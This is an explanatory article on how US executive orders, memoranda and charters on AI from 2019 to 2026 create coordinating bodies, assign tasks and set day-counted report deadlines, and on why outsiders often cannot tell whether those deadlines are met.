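# How US executive orders give AI task forces their mandates and report deadlines, and how often the deadlines are met

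## What a presidential directive on AI is and who carries it out

A presidential directive is a written instruction from the president of the United States to federal officials. Since 2019, presidents have made much of federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) through these directives. Typically the president names an official, assigns a task (write a report, issue guidance, form a task force) and sets a deadline in days. Officials meet some of these deadlines and miss others, and people outside government cannot always tell which. The kind of document the president signs explains part of this pattern, because it affects whether the public sees the text. The wording of the task explains much of the rest.

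Asking officials for reports is among the oldest uses of presidential directives. George Washington asked the heads of the executive departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. Historians now regard that request as one of the first executive orders, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members of Congress.

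### Orders, memoranda and charters

The best-known kind of directive is the executive order. Each order has a number, and the government generally publishes it in the Federal Register, its official daily journal. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, though hardly anyone disputes that they have it. An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated.

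Most orders are reviewed before the president signs them, under a procedure that John F. Kennedy set by executive order in 1962. A draft goes first to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in the White House, which circulates it to the agencies concerned. They comment on policy and law, commonly over three drafts. Lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then check that the order is lawful. For deadlines, the agencies' comments are the most important part of the review, because the officials who will have to deliver in 30 or 90 days should have a chance to object to the time limit. They do not always get that chance, since presidents have issued significant orders without following the procedure. Richards notes that skipping it has no legal consequence.

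A presidential memorandum does much the same job as an executive order, but less formally. The National Archives classes memoranda as "administrative orders", which are not numbered. The Office of Legal Counsel has advised that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its title. The practical difference is publication. By statute (44 U.S.C. 1505), the government must print executive orders in the Federal Register, except those that lack "general applicability and legal effect" or bind only federal agencies and their staff. Read literally, the exception for agency-only orders would cover many AI orders, but the government generally prints them anyway. A memorandum appears there only if the president determines that it has general applicability and legal effect, which makes memoranda harder to track, as PBS points out in a guide to the various forms.

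Presidents use national security memoranda for defense and intelligence matters. Each administration tends to rename the series. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) lists National Security Presidential Directives under George W. Bush, Presidential Policy Directives under Barack Obama and National Security Presidential Memoranda under Donald Trump. The government classifies many of these documents and may release them only years or decades after the administration ends, if at all. A deadline in a classified memorandum binds the officials who receive it, but outsiders cannot count it. The main AI example from 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), is more open. Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, the White House issued a fact sheet on it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes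 several passages.

CRS has counted over 20 types of presidential directive, according to Good Authority's *Executive orders and their cousins*, but only executive orders, memoranda and national security memoranda matter for AI deadlines.

A task-force charter ranks below all of them. It is a working document that sets out what a coordinating body (a council, committee or task force of officials from several agencies) is to do. The members may adopt it themselves, as the White House's Super Intelligence Force did on 15 October 2026, the day of its first official meeting. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the adoption started a 120-day window for the force to work out how the government should handle AI. The publication rule in 44 U.S.C. 1505 does not appear to cover a document that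 only organizes officials' work, and the news came out through an announcement that Gold's outlet, Semafor, received first.

### Whom a directive binds

Presidential directives bind officials. Executive orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", as a House of Representatives committee wrote in 1957, in a passage quoted by Richards. An agency that receives an order may write a rule, change what it buys or attach conditions to a grant, which can then affect companies. A charter is narrower because it governs the officials who sit on the body and their staff. Members of the Super Intelligence Force agreed at their first meeting to commission a report and discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account that Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, relays from Bloomberg.

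Some executive orders also place requirements on private companies. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 mainly instructed agencies, but the law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* notes that its requirements for companies included reports from the developers of certain large general-purpose models. By contrast, Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 lets developers choose whether to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, and section 3(c) bars reading this arrangement as a mandatory license or permit.

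A directive with no end date stays in force under a new president until that president or a later one revokes it. Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Any outstanding task lost its legal basis that day, so anyone counting the order's met deadlines has to decide how to treat tasks that agencies never had the chance to finish. Congress can also refuse money for carrying out a directive and, where the president relied on a power that Congress delegated, cancel the directive by statute.

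### The offices that do the work

A handful of offices turn up in almost every AI directive or in the record of what became of it.

Besides circulating drafts, OMB reviews agencies' budgets and rules and issues guidance that they must follow, so a president who wants the whole government to change how it buys or uses AI usually has OMB write the instructions. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), also in the White House, advises the president on science and coordinates research policy across agencies. Its director, Michael Kratsios, is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, and AI orders often assign him tasks under that longer title.

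The Commerce Department matters to AI policy chiefly because it houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (Wiley Rein, 2026) describes NIST's role as developing voluntary AI standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks with industry and other interested parties. Presidents often assign such work to the Secretary of Commerce "through" the director of NIST, so the secretary answers for work that NIST's staff do. Tasks about staffing go to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which administers the rules for hiring and managing the civil service. Order 14409 gave OPM 60 days to widen the hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists in a federal program called the United States Tech Force.

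The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of mostly non-government members that studies questions and writes reports but runs no programs. The Super Intelligence Force turned to PCAST for its report on AI risk. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses); and "model control and accountability".

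The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor, and the president cannot assign it tasks. It later examines whether agencies did what a law or directive required.

### One dated sentence, taken apart

The basic unit of a presidential directive on AI is the dated requirement, a single sentence that contains a deadline. Section 2(d) of Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is a good example because it has all the usual parts.

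| Part of the sentence | What section 2(d) contains |
| --- | --- |
| Who must act | The Secretary of the Treasury |
| Whom the Secretary must consult | The National Cyber Director; the Secretary of War, represented by the head of the National Security Agency (NSA); the Secretary of Homeland Security, represented by the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| What must exist at the end | "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" |
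| By when | "Within 30 days of the date of this order" |

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, so the 30-day deadline fell on 2 July, the date CRS also gives. Only the Treasury Secretary is responsible for the result, though the other officials have a right to be consulted and can slow the work down. ("Secretary of War" is the administration's secondary title for the Secretary of Defense.) The Treasury Secretary must also work "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and with operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The collaboration is voluntary because the president is instructing his own officials and leaving the companies free to decline.

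This task calls for a new body rather than a document. Under Trump's order, the clearinghouse is to find and confirm software flaws, keep different teams' scans from interfering with each other, and set priorities for repairing the flaws and distributing patches. The 30-day deadline applies to forming the clearinghouse, and its work has no end date. The order doesn't define what counts as forming it, so whether Treasury met the deadline depends on the definition used. The order also provided no new money. It is subject to available appropriations, and CRS noted in July that Treasury's fiscal year 2027 budget did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse.

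The neighboring provisions differ in how easily a reader can check whether they were carried out. Under section 2(c), the Secretary of Homeland Security had the same 30 days to release "Binding Operational Directives and other guidance as appropriate", meaning cybersecurity instructions to civilian agencies, and a reader can look for a released directive. Under section 2(b), the Secretary of War had 30 days to "prioritize the cyber defense" of his department's systems by taking appropriate action, and it is hard to say what would count as missing that deadline. Under section 2(e), OMB's director had only to determine whether any existing grant programs have money for AI tools that detect software flaws, which an official could do without publishing anything. Section 3 includes a classified process, due within 60 days, for testing the cyber abilities of AI models.

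CRS divided the order into nine tasks: five due on 2 July, three due on 1 August, and an instruction to prosecutors with no deadline. The order takes up three pages of the Federal Register. Biden's 2023 order takes up 36, and Akin Gump counted more than twenty agencies with tasks under it, with deadlines of 30 to 365 days.

### The main AI directives, 2019 to 2026

Trump has issued executive orders on AI much more often in his second term than in his first. The administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists thirteen of his orders up to June 2026, only two of them from his first term. The earlier one, from February 2019, launched what Pierce and Altvater (2019), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, called a coordinated federal strategy for AI.

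"EO" stands for executive order, and the dates in the table are dates of signature. The Federal Register printed Biden's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) two days after he signed it. It printed Trump's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) four days after signing, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) after five days, and *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) after eight. Where a president counts days from "the date of this order", as in section 2(d), the days between signing and publication count toward the deadline.

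| Directive | Signed | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (EO) | 11 February 2019 | Launch a federal AI strategy centered on research and development |
| *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (EO) | 3 December 2020 | Guide agencies' own use of AI |
| EO 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Make the development and use of AI safe, secure and trustworthy |
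| EO 14148 | 20 January 2025 | Revoke EO 14110, along with other Biden directives |
| EO 14179 | 23 January 2025 | Remove barriers to American leadership in AI |
| *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (EO) | 23 April 2025 | Promote AI education for young people |
| Three EOs signed together | 23 July 2025 | Speed up permits for data centers; promote exports of American AI; keep "woke AI" out of the federal government |
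| EO 14363 | 24 November 2025 | Start the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific discovery |
| EO 14365 | 11 December 2025 | Establish a national AI policy framework and counter state laws that obstruct it |
| EO 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Strengthen cyber defenses and set up voluntary government access to the most capable models |
| NSPM-11 | 5 June 2026 | Speed up the development and use of AI for national security |
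| EO 14434 | 29 September 2026 | Replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage and propose a new legal definition |

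## How a directive creates a coordinating body and defines its job

Several AI directives create a group of officials as well as assigning tasks. In section 12 of Order 14110, for example, Biden wrote that "There is established, within the Executive Office of the President," a White House AI Council, and named its chair, members and function. A complete founding clause of this kind would state how the body is created, which office hosts it, who chairs it, who sits on it, what it does, who staffs and pays for it, what power it has over agencies, and when it ends. In practice, presidents describe the chair and members in detail but write almost nothing about how the body is funded or when it ends.

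Presidents have set up and used AI coordinating bodies in different ways. Trump gave work to the Select Committee on AI in Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019). Biden created the White House AI Council in 2023. Trump created a task force on AI education in April 2025 through Order 14277, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (White House, 2025). That December, he called for an AI Litigation Task Force in Order 14365 to challenge state AI laws.

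### The parts of a founding clause

A president can create a body outright, tell an official to create one, or give work to one that already exists. The White House AI Council and the AI Education Task Force formally existed as soon as the orders were signed. Trump instead gave the Attorney General 30 days to establish the AI Litigation Task Force, so the body itself could be created late. In Order 14110, Biden likewise gave OMB's director 60 days to convene a council on agencies' own use of AI, and a White House deputy chief of staff 45 days to convene a task force on hiring AI specialists.

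The Select Committee was already at work when Trump assigned it tasks in Order 13859 in February 2019. The White House's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* dates it to June 2018. It belongs to the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level group through which presidents coordinate science policy. An existing committee already has members and a charter, so it can start on a 90-day task right away. But the tasks have to suit a committee designed for something else, in this case coordinating research. If a later president revoked Order 13859, the tasks would lapse but the committee would remain, because the NSTC created it. By contrast, Order 14110 itself created the White House AI Council, and Trump revoked that order.

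A coordinating body draws on its host's staff and legal powers. The Justice Department employs litigators and conducts the government's lawsuits, so a task force under the Attorney General can go to court without waiting for another agency. A council in the Executive Office of the President is closer to the president but has to rely on departments to run programs. The education task force has "White House" in its name, but Trump didn't specify a host office. He made OSTP's director its chair, so OSTP presumably does the daily work.

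Chairs bring the powers of their other jobs. OMB's director was to chair Biden's council on agencies' own use of AI and, after consulting it, to issue guidance on the same subject. Agencies would have to follow that guidance even if they ignored the council's meetings. The Select Committee has three co-chairs, from OSTP, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Charter of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. All three offices fund research or set priorities for it, which fits the committee's purpose but gives it little power over regulators. Trump named no chair for the litigation task force and left its leadership to the Attorney General.

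Membership lists range from very long to nonexistent. Biden's list for the White House AI Council had 28 posts besides the chair, including the Secretary of State and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He let members send "their designees", so the council could have met without any cabinet secretaries. The education task force has eight named members besides its chair, and the order doesn't mention substitutes. For the Select Committee, the NSTC chose officials a level or two below the cabinet, such as the undersecretaries for research at Defense and for science at Energy. They know the programs better than a secretary would but may have to consult their departments before committing to anything. Trump listed no members for the litigation task force. He required only that it consult four White House advisers "from time to time" about which state laws to challenge.

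The description of the job matters most to anyone who later wants to check the work. The White House AI Council was to coordinate agencies' activities to ensure, among other things, "timely implementation" of AI policies, but Section 12 doesn't require the council to write a report or set it a deadline. The education task force has more definite duties. Within 90 days it had to plan a Presidential AI Challenge, a competition for students and educators, and identify existing federal AI resources that could help schools. It also had to announce partnerships with AI companies, universities and nonprofits as they formed, and "work to ensure" that teaching materials were ready within 180 days of the first announcement. The litigation task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, but the order doesn't say how many lawsuits to file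 or by when.

None of the four orders provides staff or money for the body it creates or uses. Each is "subject to the availability of appropriations". The only cost Trump assigned in Order 14365 was that of publishing it, which the Commerce Department pays.

All four orders also contain the same sentence protecting the powers that the law gives to departments, agencies and their heads. If Congress gave a decision to the Secretary of Labor, a task force cannot take it over, even with the president's backing. A body's power over agencies therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as the chair's influence or a role in deciding who must do the work. The Select Committee's charter describes its purpose as advice and assistance, but Trump gave its co-chairs considerable power in Order 13859 by letting them determine which agencies count as "implementing agencies". Those agencies then had to pursue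 the order's six objectives, and any with regulatory powers had to review those powers.

The presidents set no end date for any of the four bodies. A drafter could set a date or have the body dissolve once it delivers a report. Either would show when the work should be finished. Without either, a body can stop meeting but still formally exist.

| Body | Advises | Coordinates | Acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
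| Select Committee on AI (2019 order) | Yes: the NSTC, the White House and, on cloud computing, the president | Yes: research and the 2019 strategy | Only in part: its co-chairs choose the agencies that must act |
| White House AI Council (2023) | Section 12 gives it no such duty | Yes: AI policy across the government | No |
| AI Education Task Force (2025) | No reports to the president required | Yes: federal work on AI education | Yes: plans the competition and announces partnerships |
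| AI Litigation Task Force (2025) | No | No, though it consults the White House | Yes: challenges state laws |

The names don't reliably show these differences, since both "task forces" act and so does much of the government they coordinate with. The administration's web page, *AI education*, describes the education task force as "planning and implementing" the competition, but under the order the agencies represented on the task force hold it.

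### Asking what the federal role should be

Some tasks in AI directives are meant to determine what the federal government can or should do about AI. The Super Intelligence Force's 120-day assignment covers this question broadly, while earlier orders split it into narrower questions.

A directive can require agencies to list the powers they already hold. Under section 6 of Order 13859, OMB had 180 days to issue a memorandum on how agencies should approach AI regulation. Implementing agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to "review their authorities relevant to applications of AI" and to send OMB plans for following the memorandum. This is a sensible place to start because agencies know their own statutes. But each agency looks only at its own powers, so a problem that falls between two agencies' powers may appear in neither review, and OMB, which receives all the plans,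 would have to notice it.

Presidents can also ask agencies to reinterpret existing laws. In Order 14365, Trump gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to issue a statement explaining how the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The statement must cover when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The order also requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Reinterpreting existing laws could expand the federal role without a vote in Congress, though courts may reject the new interpretations.

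Orders to find gaps tend to be narrower, because a gap exists only in relation to a goal. A 2019 order meant to increase AI research gave OMB and the Select Committee 90 days to investigate what kept researchers from using federal data. It also gave the Select Committee 180 days to recommend to the president how federally funded researchers could make better use of cloud computing. In 2023 Biden gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to report on gaps in AI talent for national defense and required the report to include recommendations on the department's difficulties in hiring certain noncitizens.

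If existing powers are not enough, the president can ask advisers to propose a law, though Congress can ignore the proposal. Section 8 of Order 14365 tells two White House advisers to recommend a single federal AI framework that would override conflicting state laws. The framework must not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, states' own purchase and use of AI, or most matters of data-center infrastructure. Section 8 sets no deadline, although the Commerce, FTC and broadband-funding tasks in the same order all have 90 days.

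In most of these cases the president assigned the job to named officials and gave the coordinating body a supporting role or none. That makes it easier to tell who is responsible for a late answer. It also means officials often answer the question one agency at a time.

### When outsiders join, the public can watch

A drafter who wants companies or academics on a coordinating body has to take into account the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972. That year, a House committee estimated that 2,600 to 3,200 interagency and advisory committees existed. It could not be more exact because many agencies were unable to list their own committees. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008), a manual on how agencies may spend money, summarizes the act's theory as "start when you are needed and quit when you are done".

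A committee under FACA must file a detailed charter before it meets or takes any action. It must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, open it to the public and keep detailed minutes. By default, the committee ends after two years unless the government renews it.

FACA's definition of an advisory committee excludes any group made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal officers and employees. The White House AI Council and the education task force consist of officials. So does the Select Committee, according to its charter, and so would a litigation team of Justice Department lawyers. FACA therefore gives the public no right to attend their meetings or read their minutes, though adding even one outside member could change that.

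The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) gives drafters a reason to involve companies in a body's work without making them members. Under Order 14277, AI companies are partners that help develop teaching materials. The Select Committee's charter lets it receive "ad hoc advice from various private-sector groups" as far as FACA allows. It isn't always clear when regular advice from the same outsiders makes them a committee under the act, and GAO calls the act's scope its "most hotly litigated" issue.

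The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee is an example of the open version. In a 2020 statute, Congress required the Commerce Department to create it, and the department's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) cites that statute as its authority. Its members come from universities, companies, civil-society groups and federal laboratories. It advises the president on matters including progress in carrying out the national AI initiative and whether the interagency strategy is working. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9414*, the committee needs a FACA charter but is exempt from section 14 of the act, which contains the two-year limit.

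### Who may pay for an interagency body

A group of officials can fall outside FACA and still be subject to laws on spending. Congress has tried to control spending on such groups since 1842, when it reacted to a commission President Tyler had appointed to investigate the New York customs house. It passed another law in 1909, after Theodore Roosevelt created a commission on fine arts without asking Congress. According to GAO, the 1909 law lost much of its force in less than two months because the Attorney General concluded that it did not cover groups of officials working on matters within their jobs.

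The surviving text, section 1346 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, bans using public money for the expenses of "a commission, council, board, or similar group". Two exceptions matter for AI bodies. The ban does not cover groups "authorized by law", and the authorization can be fairly general. Subsection (b), which dates from 1945, also lets agencies pay for an interagency group that works on matters "of interest common to executive agencies" and includes a representative of the paying agency. Members get no extra salary for belonging.

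Taken alone, subsection (b) would let a president create a task force and fund it indefinitely by "passing the hat" among agencies, as GAO puts it. Congress objected to this in the 1960s and banned it through a rider, a provision attached to a spending law. The rider first appeared in several appropriation acts for 1969. By the early 1970s it covered the whole government, and Congress repeated it each year. The fiscal 2006 version bars the use of any appropriation for "interagency financing" of boards, councils, committees or similar groups without "prior and specific statutory approval" for support from more than one agency. An executive order cannot supply that approval, and GAO has concluded that the rider overrides the permission in subsection (b).

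The Federal Executive Boards show the rider's effect. President Kennedy created these groups in 1961 to coordinate federal offices outside Washington, and their member agencies shared the cost until the rider barred them from doing so. GAO's own field managers asked why they had to pay their board assessments with their own money, and in 1974 GAO answered that neither it nor any other agency could pay the assessments. Congress exempted the boards in 1996.

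GAO concluded in 1986 that, despite the rider, a single agency can pay all of a group's costs if it has a "primary interest" in the work, meaning that success would further its own mission. Other agencies may send people to meetings, because attendance alone doesn't count as support, but they can't contribute cash or in-kind help. For an AI task force, this probably means that the chair's or host's budget determines the size of any shared staff.

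The Select Committee may have had an easier time sharing costs, because the fiscal 2006 law allowed agencies to jointly fund projects, workshops and studies that serve the purposes of its parent body, the NSTC. Such exceptions are in annual laws, so a task force's lawyers have to check the wording in force that year. The consequences of a mistake are mild, since the body returns the money to the agency that gave it.

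Congress also set a time limit in 1944 to rein in the bodies Franklin Roosevelt had created. Under section 1347 of the same title, an "agency" more than a year old needs a specific appropriation or authorization to keep paying its expenses. The Justice Department interprets this as exempting bodies that only advise and covering any body that "acts on behalf of the government or exerts any governmental power". The 1945 permission for interagency groups largely lifts the limit for them, so the education task force, which turned one in April 2026, seems safe even though it does more than advise. The litigation task force cannot use that exception because it sits inside one department. The Justice Department would probably answer that the task force is a team of its own lawyers, whose work Congress already funds, and not a separate agency. That seems right, but the argument depends on the task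 force having no real existence apart from the department.

### A body that Congress creates

Congress can also write a founding clause, and it tends to include details that presidents leave out. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The text appears in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. The committee must write policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and study where the technology and US adversaries are heading. It must also develop a strategy for adopting advanced AI while ensuring that people can override the systems.

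The committee's co-chairs are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Congress also gave seats to the holders of 11 other posts, mostly the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the department's undersecretaries. The committee must meet at least every three months. The Deputy Secretary must send its findings to the congressional defense committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the Deputy Secretary must make the unclassified part public. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

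A new president could not revoke this committee by executive order, because only Congress can repeal the section or change its dates. The public will also be entitled to the report whether or not FACA applies. FACA might apply because the Secretary may add representatives of innovation centers in a network that Congress defined to include companies and universities. However, the section covers only one department and has no penalty for lateness and no dedicated funding.

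Congress had already written a fuller version for the whole government in the law behind the national AI initiative. *Coordination by Interagency Committee*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the OSTP director to "establish or designate" a committee to coordinate federal AI programs, so an existing group can take the job. OSTP supplies one co-chair, and Commerce, NSF and the Energy Department take turns supplying the other. The committee had two years from 1 January 2021 to produce a strategic plan and must update it at least every three years. It must also send Congress a report with a summarized budget within 90 days of each presidential budget request. A separate office supports the committee and "shall have sufficient staff", including people on loan from the agencies. Each year the OSTP director must send Congress an estimate of the office's cost, with a summary of what each agency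 will contribute.

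## How a reporting clock is written and counted

Presidents usually set a deadline as a number of days from a stated event. This count is the task's reporting clock, and the date of the event is the trigger date. Congress, by contrast, set calendar dates for the Defense Department's AI committee, such as 31 January 2027 for its findings. A deadline's firmness also depends on what must be produced (the deliverable), who receives it, and whether the public can see it.

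### From trigger to publication

Most AI deadlines run from the day the president signs the order, which anyone can look up. Other triggers cause problems when they are not public or when someone can delay them. In the Federal Register text of Order 14110, Biden told the head of the patent office to recommend executive actions on copyright and AI. The recommendations were due within 270 days of the order or 180 days after the Copyright Office published a study, "whichever comes later". The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, and Biden set no date for the study, so the recommendations could not be late until it was published. The starting date of the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day deadline is in dispute.

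Some instructions have no clock. In Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told three White House advisers to "immediately review" everything agencies had done under Biden's order. "Immediately" sets a start for the review but no deadline for finishing it.

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, includes both a firm deliverable and a very soft one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War 90 days, until Thursday 3 September 2026, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. This deliverable is firm because one official is responsible and the directive already exists, so anyone with both versions can compare them. But Trump asked for an update that respects the chain of command and fits the memorandum's general policy without listing specific changes, so a light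 revision could qualify.

The same memorandum gives the director of OPM 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of outside AI experts. One planning meeting would arguably meet this requirement, and there is no deadline for establishing the reserve itself. Another provision sets a 90-day deadline for a classified annex but doesn't name anyone to write it.

When an order names the recipient of a report, the recipient has a reason to ask for it if it doesn't arrive. The Genesis Mission order requires the Energy Secretary to report annually to the president through the president's science adviser and OMB's director, so two offices should notice if the report is missing. The order also gave the secretary 90 days to "identify" computing resources for the mission, but it names no recipient for that task, and a list in the department's own files would apparently satisfy it.

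An order can set a deadline for a report without requiring officials to publish it. Biden gave PCAST, his council of science advisers, 180 days to report on AI in scientific research and told it to make the report public. He set the same deadline for two reports on AI and workers, but officials only had to submit those to him. NSPM-11 gives several agencies 120 days to develop a strategy for managing AI risks, and four White House officials then review the strategy "prior to publication". The memorandum sets no time limit for the review or the publication, so the agencies could meet their deadline months before the public sees the strategy.

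### Which tasks get how many days

The table counts each place where one of five AI directives sets a deadline in days from its own signing. A single deadline may cover several tasks. For example, Section 3 of Order 14409 sets one 60-day deadline for a testing process and a voluntary framework for companies, and CRS counted these as two tasks.

| Days allowed | EO 14110 (2023) | EO 14179 (Jan. 2025) | EO 14363 (Nov. 2025) | EO 14409 (June 2026) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Examples |
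| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Form a cybersecurity clearinghouse |
| 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Convene a hiring task force; ask the public which occupations lack workers |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Revise two OMB memoranda; list 20 scientific challenges |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Launch a pilot that shares computing power with researchers; update the weapons directive |
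| 120 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Publish guidance on AI-assisted inventions; speed up the buying of AI models |
| 150 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI |
| 180 | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Report on AI's effects on the labor market; write a national AI action plan |
| 240 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Report on ways to label AI-generated content; review robotic laboratories |
| 270 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Write safety guidelines for AI developers |
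| 365 or one year | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Report on AI in criminal justice |
| 540 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Establish four research institutes |

Short deadlines mostly go to tasks that an official can finish by making a decision or calling a meeting. Work that needs new technical methods or advice from outside government tends to get 180 days or more. Biden allowed 270 days for a public consultation on AI models that anyone can download, and the same for plans to promote AI standards abroad.

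Workload doesn't fully explain how long the deadlines are. In the Federal Register text of Order 14409, Trump allowed 60 days for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. Biden had given the Energy Department 270 days to plan how it would develop its own tests for nuclear, biological and other threats, and to carry out that plan as far as law and funding allowed. The two jobs differ, but both involve building tests for dangerous abilities, and the shorter deadline probably reflects urgency more than workload.

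Long deadlines are politically risky because a new president can revoke the order before they arrive. The 540-day deadline, which is longer than the 365-day maximum in Akin Gump's summary, fell on 22 April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order.

Except for 365 days and one year, every length in the table is a multiple of 15. The directives and the rules for drafting them don't explain why. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 11030* (1962), the text of Kennedy's order on how to prepare executive orders, has formatting rules, such as a left margin of about an inch and a half, but no rule on how to choose or count deadlines. Agencies use similar numbers in their own documents. The Office of the Federal Register's *Table of Effective Dates and Time Periods* (2007) has columns for 15, 30, 45, 60 and 90 days, which suggests that these lengths are customary but doesn't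 explain why.

My best guess is that drafters think in months and half-months and then write them as days, but there is no direct evidence for this.

The 29 deadlines of 180 days in Order 14110 fit this explanation. They cover jobs as different as a report on the electric grid and a review of the skills civil engineers need. Separate estimates for each job would be unlikely to produce the same number 29 times.

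### When one task starts the next

A chained deadline runs from the day officials finish an earlier task. The Genesis Mission order, which Trump signed on 24 November 2025, has one chained deadline and six that run from the day of signing. The dates below are based on the text the White House posted.

| Task | Time allowed | Last day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy Secretary sends the president's science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges | 60 days | Friday 23 January 2026 |
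| Science adviser reviews the list and coordinates an expanded one | 30 days after receiving the list | Sunday 22 February 2026, if the list arrived on its last day |
| Energy Secretary identifies computing resources | 90 days | Sunday 22 February 2026 |
| Energy Secretary identifies the first data and models and plans how to add more datasets | 120 days | Tuesday 24 March 2026 |
| Energy Secretary reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities | 240 days | Wednesday 22 July 2026 |
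| Energy Secretary seeks to demonstrate a first working version of the mission's computing platform | 270 days | Friday 21 August 2026 |
| Energy Secretary sends the president the first annual report | 1 year | Tuesday 24 November 2026 |

Because the deadlines are chained, a delay by the Energy Department doesn't reduce the science adviser's time. If the list had arrived a week late, on 30 January, he would still have had 30 days, until 1 March. If it had never arrived, his review would never have come due, and someone counting missed deadlines would record only one, even though two tasks were left undone.

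The demonstration, by contrast, is due within 270 days of signing, even if the list is late. It must address at least one of the challenges identified under section 4, which calls for the list, so a delay leaves less time to build a demonstration that does so. After the expanded list is ready, agencies must use the platform for research on those challenges, but this requirement has no deadline.

Order 14110 set 14 deadlines whose clocks started only after a later event. The longest chain of these deadlines concerned labeling AI-generated content. The Commerce Secretary had 240 days to report on existing methods, then 180 days from that report to develop guidance. OMB's director then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own content. If each office had used all its time, the deadlines would have fallen on 26 June 2024, 23 December 2024 and 21 June 2025. Trump revoked the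 order before the last date.

A drafter can also put tasks in sequence but count each deadline from the signing date. Biden gave the Defense and Homeland Security secretaries 180 days to complete pilot projects that used AI to find software flaws, and 270 days to report the results. This makes the final deadline predictable, but officials who finish the first task late have less time for the next and may have to rush it.

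### Verbs, from "publish" to "consider"

The verb often determines whether an outsider can tell that officials did the task. The table ranks five common verbs from easiest to hardest to check.

| Verb | Example | What an outsider can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish | The patent office had 120 days to publish guidance on AI and inventorship | The document and its date |
| Submit to the President | The Labor Secretary had 180 days to submit a report on help for displaced workers | Usually nothing, unless an official confirms delivery or releases the report |
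| Establish | The Health Secretary had 90 days to establish an AI task force | An announcement or a first meeting, though either may fall short of a working body |
| Prioritize | The Secretary of War had 30 days to prioritize cyber defense | Perhaps changes in spending or staffing, which rarely have a clear date |
| Consider | The Secretary of State had 120 days to consider starting a rulemaking on exchange visitors | Very little, since deciding against the rule also complies |

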